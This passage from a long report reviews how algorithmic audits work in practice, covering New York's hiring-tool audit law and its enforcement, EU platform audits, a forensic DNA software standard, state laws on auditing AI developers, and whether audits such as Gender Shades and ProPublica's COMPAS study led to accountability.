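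Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules let auditors use "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. An employer with a strict cut-off could therefore publish results that mostly reflect employers with lenient ones.

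The law requires auditors to divide by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. For 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer started using the tool, though employers must publish it. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have broken the rule on yearly audits or stopped using the tool, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues also faced.

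### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's review, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), covered July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

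The city relied on complaints to find other breaches, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. Many breaches would go unreported even if the helpline worked, because the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The 17 problems are potential breaches that nobody has tested in court, and they concern only employers that had published something. The review therefore shows that officials overlooked problems in the documents they checked, but not how many employers illegally published nothing.

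### Yearly platform audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover far more than hiring audits do, including how platforms moderate content, recommend posts and manage risks to society. The platforms had published the first audits by the end of 2024.

Unlike the New York audits, the platform audits often reached an unfavourable conclusion. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for the accounting firm KPMG, report that 18 of the 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified opinion. A qualified opinion can mean that a platform met most of its duties and failed a few, so this does not show that 18 platforms were badly run. KPMG was also one of the auditors and benefits if people see the audits as tough.

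Critics have focused on what the auditors tested. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law and did little to assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems. In some cases the platform itself had defined the benchmark for compliance. For example, if the law requires a platform to handle complaints promptly and the platform defines that as within 30 days, an auditor can confirm that it met the target without judging whether 30 days is prompt. The benchmarks are public, so others can question whether they are adequate.

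Auditors also had no common method. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of the first reports, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok, and focused on three of the Act's rules that involve algorithms. It found inconsistent methods and uneven technical depth. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, the lack of shared benchmarks makes it hard to compare how well platforms handle the disclosure of influencers' paid posts. Most of the firms had gained their experience in financial and sustainability auditing, which doesn't necessarily prepare them to judge such questions.

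Three large firms, KPMG, Deloitte and EY, did nearly all the first audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of them already had business relationships with the platforms. X used a smaller firm, FTI Consulting. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes FTI's report as relatively critical. It included negative opinions on X's management of systemic risks, which the European Commission was already investigating. X later changed its auditor, while most platforms kept theirs.

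X may have dropped FTI for being strict, as the industrial plants in Gujarat could do with their auditors, or it may have had other reasons. It is also unclear whether FTI was stricter than the large firms, because X may have complied less well than other platforms. Two auditors would have to examine the same platform independently to separate these explanations.

### A standard that audits could meet without achieving its aims

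Lawmakers could respond to such inconsistency with a detailed standard, but that works only if the standard requires the right things. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares a sample from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one account of whose DNA is in the sample than another. Laboratories have used one such program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

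A laboratory must test the software before using it in casework. One purpose is to learn which samples the software can handle, since its results become less reliable when, for example, a mixture contains DNA from more people. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits, although the laboratory conducting them wants to use the software.

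They judged that all five public reports they examined could count as compliant, but that every one fell short of the aims set out in the standard and its factsheet. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to use observed failures to set limits on when analysts may use the software. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. The drafters also wanted tests of the whole process, including the analysts' own choices, but the reported tests mostly measured the software. Under several requirements, a laboratory need only "consider" or "address" an issue, which it can do with little or no testing.

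In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, judges excluded results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested successfully. A defendant cannot make that argument if the laboratory has set no range. Judges may also take compliance as a sign of quality, as in *United States v. Anderson*, where the court counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

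Five reports are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the researchers had to judge what the standard was meant to require. They did not show that the software ever gave a wrong answer. Even so, their study helps explain why Local Law 144's exact formulas were not enough. That law left employers to decide whether it covered them, while ASB 018 is clear about which software it covers but vague about how much testing is enough. Either kind of vagueness lets an organisation comply without doing what the rule was meant to make it do.

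### State laws on auditing AI developers

Three US states passed laws on outside assessment of AI developers in 2026, but only Illinois clearly requires developers to undergo it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July. It requires major frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, adds in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the Act has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, and update it every year. Neither account gives a start date for the audits or the penalty for missing one.

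California started by regulating AI auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, sets standards for their independence and bars anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit.

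That ban could have side effects, depending on how the state interprets "AI audit". A newspaper that sent paired applications to a hiring system might have to register first if the term covered any outside test, but not if it covered only audits that a company commissions.

Virginia has gone less far. Its law, HB 797, requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. According to the Transparency Coalition, legislators should have a bill to consider in early 2027.

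### Whether there is anyone to do the audits

One worry about the Illinois law is that few people are qualified to do the audits it requires. Bramwell (2026) goes further in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objecting that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". AI auditors mostly lack the licences, shared standards and disciplinary body that accountants have, though organisations such as METR already assess frontier models.

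Supporters can answer that a legal requirement creates the demand a profession needs to grow. New York offers some evidence for this, since Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors at work within about 16 months of the law taking effect. But many of those auditors' reports had serious gaps, which suggests that a mandate can produce auditors faster than it produces good audits. Calculating an impact ratio is also much easier than judging whether a frontier developer has its catastrophic risks under control.

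Another reply is that states can develop the auditing profession while requiring audits, as with California's register and standards or the licences Virginia is considering. This is more convincing, although a register's value depends on its entry requirements. One state's rules also don't bind auditors who work only in another, so Illinois would benefit from California's standards only if it or its auditors chose to adopt them.

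Neither reply deals with the lack of agreed methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Cotra made a similar argument about the evidence on loss of control. Training more auditors would not solve this problem. Until researchers solve it, an Illinois auditor could be more confident in judging whether a developer followed its published safety framework than whether the framework is good enough. Checking compliance would still be useful, because the public now often has only the developer's word that it followed its framework.

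### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places the main duty on the vendor, while New York placed it on the employer. Before selling a high-risk system, a category that includes most software that screens job applicants, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The vendor then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

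For hiring software, the vendor does all this itself, under a procedure called internal control. No outside body has to take part, so the assessment is not an independent audit. Some biometric systems do need an outside body's approval if the vendor has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require outside approval. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

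The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring software and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring software and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for products.

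The Act covers much more than Local Law 144, and the vendor's duties still apply if an employer gives the score slightly less weight. But rejected applicants may learn less from the Act, because it requires vendors to show their technical files only to the authorities, on request, while New York employers have to publish their pass rates by sex and race.

### What observing a law can show

Researchers can count published audits, missing notices and misrouted calls, but these counts do not show whether a law has reduced discrimination. Even a steady rise in New York's impact ratios would not show this, because employers might be publishing only their best results or choosing different data. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Not using the tools removes any bias they would have introduced, but the recruiters who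 replace them may discriminate more or less, and no one has to publish the recruiters' pass rates.

None of these studies had a comparison group, so none could estimate the law's effect. Researchers could compare New York with nearby cities before and after July 2023, but they would need hiring records by sex and race, which few employers release. They would not need those records if they sent employers matched applications from invented candidates. It is too late to collect such data for New York from before the law, but researchers could still do so elsewhere before other hiring laws take effect.

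Governments could also build comparisons into the laws. The European Commission could ask for powers to assign auditors to a random half of the platforms and let the others choose their own, much as the Gujarat experiment did. If assigned auditors reported more failures, the difference would probably be due to who chose the auditor. In New York, officials could interview 200 randomly chosen employers about how they use hiring software to estimate how many employers the law covers and how many of those break it. Searching websites cannot provide these estimates.

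The effects of the Illinois law will be harder to measure. Its main purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and most years would probably pass without one even without audits. Researchers will have to use indirect measures, such as how many serious faults auditors find that a developer had missed and how many of those the developer fixes. They could count these only if the published audits list individual faults and later audits record which ones were fixed.

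## Whether audits and disclosure lead to accountability

Lawmakers can require an audit, but its findings have no effect until someone with power over the system acts on them. Researchers have studied how often that happens by surveying audits and auditors and by following individual systems after someone reported a fault.

### How often audits change anything

Birhane and colleagues concluded that concrete results of audits, such as recalls, redesigns and bans, were "fairly uncommon". They used audit reports and news stories to trace what followed from 341 academic papers and from audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They counted new policies, changes to an algorithm, fines and even press coverage of an overlooked harm, as long as these followed directly from the audit.

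They gave no count, so nobody can turn that phrase into a success rate. Some of the 341 papers only discuss auditing and could hardly have changed a system directly. Others may have had effects that nobody recorded, since an academic audit can take years to influence a company or a law.

Academics seldom demanded a particular change. Only 14% of abstracts for papers that audited a product, model or algorithm contained the word "accountability". Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had the most impact, and that campaign groups often got results through the courts. Some regulators can impose penalties themselves. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

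The comparison is unfair to academics, however. Birhane and colleagues collected academic papers systematically from conference proceedings, but for journalism they examined ProPublica and The Markup, which they call two of the most prominent outlets doing this work. So they were comparing ordinary papers with famous investigations. Newspapers have presumably also published audits that changed nothing and were forgotten.

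Birhane and colleagues concluded that audits had more impact when they named a specific target and said what its owner should do, and when the auditors worked with the people affected and put effort into publicising the result. It mattered less whether the auditors worked inside or outside the company, or whether they tested the system before or after its release. These conclusions come from reading the cases, not from a statistical test. Specific demands may not have caused the greater impact, since campaigners may make them mainly when they already have a good chance of winning.

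In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) started with campaigns rather than audits, studying 40 attempts to make an organisation give up an algorithm. In 24 of them, at least one organisation did so. These figures don't give a success rate, because the researchers chose campaigns with plenty of public documentation, and campaigns that fail quietly leave little of it.

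In their timelines, most of the organisations that gave up an algorithm chose to do so, without a court order or a new law. Organisations dropped consumer products faster than government systems used on people who might not know about them. Publicity often came just before the decision. Oregon, for example, had been working for four years on a tool to predict child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

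### What auditors say they lack

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or something closely related. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Forty-three of these auditors answered a question about what they needed but lacked.

| What auditors lacked | Share of 43 auditors |
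|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before release | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Reports of harm after release | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Permission to publish a report | 37% |
| The system's technical inputs | 35% |

In the survey, more auditors lacked the power to get problems fixed than lacked any kind of information, and 80% had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, and some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

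Several interviewees said companies avoid audits for legal reasons. A company that has measured discrimination in its own system may find it harder to plead ignorance in court. Auditors' clients also keep results confidential. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for links to their work, only four linked to any results.

These are auditors' own accounts, and auditors have an interest in gaining more power. Most respondents lived in the United States. Only 12 identified themselves as in-house auditors, 16 as contracted auditors and 11 as outside auditors, too few to compare the groups with confidence.

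For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools (another version of the paper lists 435). Of the 390, 184 help auditors choose or manage standards and 116 help them measure a system's performance. Only 13 support campaigning for change, and two help auditors communicate results, both by charting datasets.

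The count exaggerates the imbalance, because writing a report or calling a regulator doesn't require special software. But the interviewees described the same gap. One said that designing an audit's "consequences and penalties" should matter as much as designing the audit. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports, so an auditor cannot easily check whether someone has already reported the same fault or how the system's owner responded.

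Outside auditors also worried about retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Facebook suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, and dropped this explanation only after the commission called it inaccurate.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Some of the best evidence that an audit can change products comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing sets of test photographs, so software could score well on them and still fail on many darker-skinned faces. They built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament and used it to test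 products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++.

All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with the group they handled best. In December 2017 the auditors sent each company the results without naming the others. They published the names in February 2018, along with a website and a video, and the *New York Times* covered the story. IBM had a new version ready within 66 days of the first notice, and the other two companies had theirs within 190 days.

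Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
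| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. For lighter-skinned men they fell by at most 0.3 points, partly because there were hardly any errors to remove. The products also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy to narrow the gap.

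The follow-up is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have improved as quickly as the audited products from a worse start. Any general improvement in face analysis would also help most where there were most errors. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, so it probably at least sped up the changes.

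The improvement may not have extended far beyond the task that auditors tested. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the only task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. By then Amazon too had released an update after auditors published its results. This suggests that companies fix what auditors measure and publish, and may leave similar faults elsewhere. As an earlier section described, federal tests later found large racial differences in a related task, matching one photograph of a face to another.

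Fixes can also cause new problems. IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs to cover a wider range of faces, but the people who had posted the photographs had never agreed to their use for facial recognition.

In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police without a federal law. Johnson and colleagues report that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended sales or use of the technology. But the three companies acted during mass protests for racial equality, so the audit only partly explains their decisions.

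### COMPAS and the dispute over the standard

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) examined COMPAS risk scores for defendants in Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. After adjusting for criminal history, age and sex, the reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a score predicting a future crime.

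Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and is now called equivant, rejected the standard. Its *Response to ProPublica* objected that the reporters' measures ignored differences in how often the two groups reoffend. The company preferred predictive parity, under which defendants with the same label should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Other researchers agreed with its criticism. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to the article, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

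ProPublica and Northpointe also argued over what counts as a high score. COMPAS sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk, and ProPublica had combined the top two. Northpointe said this inflated the error rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that, according to the company's user guide, both categories attract the interest of supervision agencies. When the reporters counted only "high" scores, the disparity grew, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

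More data could not settle the main dispute, because an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards of fairness when base rates differ between groups. One expert told ProPublica that the scores might be unbiased from a sentencing judge's point of view but biased from a defendant's.

Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The defendant, Loomis, had complained that the secret formula prevented him from challenging his score and that it took account of race and sex. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the court unanimously decided that judges may treat the score as a relevant factor but not a decisive one. Another article reposted there says the court cited ProPublica's study when it set limits on the scores, so the audit had some effect. But Loomis gained little from those limits, because the trial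 court had said it would have passed the same sentence without the score.

COMPAS stayed in use. *The Use of Risk Assessment as Prediction Instruments in Criminal Sentencings* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, analysed how consistently Wisconsin uses it in sentencing. Teaching material in CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists a defence of the tool that equivant published in 2024.

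### Why the two cases ended differently

Nobody seriously disputes that software is wrong when it calls a woman a man. IBM disputed how to count such mistakes but had no reason to defend them. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where the follow-up found 17%, because it included only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Northpointe, by contrast, could defend its error rates as a consequence of a standard it thought was right.

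The face analysis companies also had an easier problem to fix. They could add more varied photographs to their training data and sell a better product to everyone. Northpointe might have had to give up predictive parity to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants, which would have exposed it to accusations of bias against white defendants.

The customers also differed. A software developer who reads that one product fails on darker-skinned women can buy another. The auditors also named three competitors at once, which gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. Courts choose which risk tool to use, but its false alarms harm defendants, who cannot choose a different one.

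Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because any of them could explain the outcomes. A better test would need cases where the differences do not all occur together, such as an undisputed error in a tool that courts use. The two audits are also among the most famous ever published, so they are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Courts' continued use of COMPAS does not prove that they ignored valid criticism, since a judge could have understood ProPublica's finding and still preferred the other standard.

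### Where the chain breaks

In Kun's account of accountability, a forum asks an actor to explain itself, discusses the answer, reaches a judgement and can impose a sanction. The case histories include failures at each step.

Sometimes there is no recognised forum, or the people who could act as one do not know the system exists. Pittsburgh trialled predictive policing software for over a year before a public report revealed it. An academic who finds a fault may have nobody to report it to except the readers of a conference paper. In the Gender Shades case, the press and the companies' customers took the place of an official forum. Kun describes similar pressure on makers of networking equipment, who have their products tested because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. Buyers of hiring software have less reason to insist on a test, since they are not the ones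 harmed when it wrongly rejects someone.

ProPublica and Northpointe had the discussion that Kun says AI accountability often lacks, at length and in public, but no one with authority over COMPAS had to choose between their standards. The Wisconsin court decided the narrower question of whether one man's sentence was lawful. Auditors regularly face a milder form of this problem because most devise their own methods. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools.

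An organisation may also have no duty to respond. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive there accused her of lying, then withdrew the comment after an outcry. Users complained that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly with darker skin, but the company did not answer them until one complaint went viral. It then invited the person who posted that complaint to a private call. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints handled in private were less likely to get a system fixed or withdrawn, and other users never learn what the company promised.

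Authorities may not impose the sanctions a law provides for, as New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law showed, and sanctions can also fall on the wrong organisation. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care hours, and no one in the state government could explain why. After a court ruled against the way the state had introduced the algorithm, the state paid the settlement. The vendor, interRAI, paid nothing and could keep selling the system elsewhere.

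Finally, an audit that leads an organisation to drop an algorithm may not help the people already harmed. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation stopped using the algorithm but let its past decisions stand. They knew of no employer that had gone back to the applications its software had rejected. If the employer in the screening example stopped using its system after a bad audit, next year's applicants would benefit, but the women it had wrongly rejected would still have no interview.

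There are exceptions. After protests in 2020, British exam boards withdrew school-leaving grades assigned by an algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs shared $460,000, but hundreds of others whose care the state had cut in the same way received no compensation.

### The case against relying on audits

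Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018, in *Seeing without Knowing*, that people can see inside a system without being able to govern it. Information gives outsiders no power over an organisation that fears neither shame nor punishment. The organisation can hide what matters in a mass of documents, or change the system after people have inspected it. Even experts who see everything may not understand it. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine people, institutions and software together than look for the truth inside the code.

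The auditors' survey supports their point about power, since more respondents lacked a promise of repairs than lacked data. But information can still help. Missouri published its plans for a home care algorithm in advance, so legal aid groups and researchers could work with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients before anyone lost care. Johnson and colleagues found that such early notice sometimes led an agency to drop a system before it did harm. Notice was useful there because opponents had time and data, and the agency had not yet committed itself.

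A second criticism is that audits can protect companies from scrutiny. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a tool that measures the accuracy of software for predicting "criminality" from personal data. A good score could make the software look respectable without anyone asking whether such predictions are legitimate. In hiring, many researchers signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics had marketed the study it paid for as a "third-party audit". HireVue made people accept a confidentiality agreement before reading its audit. It later stopped using facial analysis, but according to Birhane and colleagues it announced changes only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

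These examples show how audit washing could work, but they don't show how often it succeeds, and none of these surveys measured whether a weak audit makes people trust a company more. In both hiring cases, critics publicly pointed out the problem, perhaps because enough information was public for them to judge. Audits may be more dangerous when nobody outside the company sees their scope or results.

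In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that audits treat harm as a technical flaw that a company can correct, and so draw attention away from stronger measures, such as bright-line rules that forbid a use outright. For example, a city could ban police facial recognition instead of requiring it to work equally well on every face. Better accuracy would not help someone who objects to the surveillance itself, and might make the surveillance more effective. Birhane and colleagues also accept that audits cannot deal with some harms, including the concentration of power in a few companies.

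### Redesigns, withdrawals and court cases

Defenders of auditing can point to systems that changed after audits found problems. Twitter used an algorithm to crop photographs for previews, and users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces. Verma and colleagues report that independent researchers and Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and that Twitter then stopped using the algorithm for most previews. Epic, whose software predicts sepsis in several hundred US hospitals, rebuilt its model after independent studies found flaws. The new version uses different inputs and predicts a different outcome, and Epic recommends that each hospital train it on data from its own patients.

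In-house reviews can also stop a product. By 2018 Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Not all companies' audits of themselves are just for show, then, but the public rarely hears about such reviews and so cannot tell how many faults companies find and ignore.

Courts have more power to force a change but take much longer. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued after an algorithm cut their care budgets, and eventually won a settlement that guaranteed their original budgets. Their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts, a level of help that few rejected job applicants could find.

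An outside audit can now lead to an official ruling against a company, but the company may not accept it. In 2025, Dutch and French equality bodies ruled against Meta over its job ads after women's rights groups brought them evidence from Global Witness. Meta rejected the French ruling, so the campaigners had a response and a judgement, but no admission or agreed remedy. The earlier American settlement over housing ads achieved more because the government had sued and a court could supervise the changes.

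These cases show that audits sometimes lead to accountability. But researchers and campaigners tend to collect successes, so it may still be true that most audits don't.

The history of facial recognition gives limited support to critics who argue that audits displace stronger measures. Campaigners cited Gender Shades in letters asking companies to stop selling the technology to police, and several US cities later banned their own agencies from using it. The audit seems to have helped the case for bans by showing legislators a concrete failure. In other fields, a company might offer an audit to avoid a ban. Evidence of that would be a legislature that dropped a planned prohibition and required audits instead.

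Johnson and colleagues found that passing a ban took far less time and money than fighting a system under existing law, and that a city can pass one before it has bought anything. But somebody still has to check whether organisations obey the ban. Palo Alto and other cities stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol. A month after Los Angeles also stopped, the software's maker changed its name to Geolitica. Public records requests then revealed that the company had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them undisclosed.
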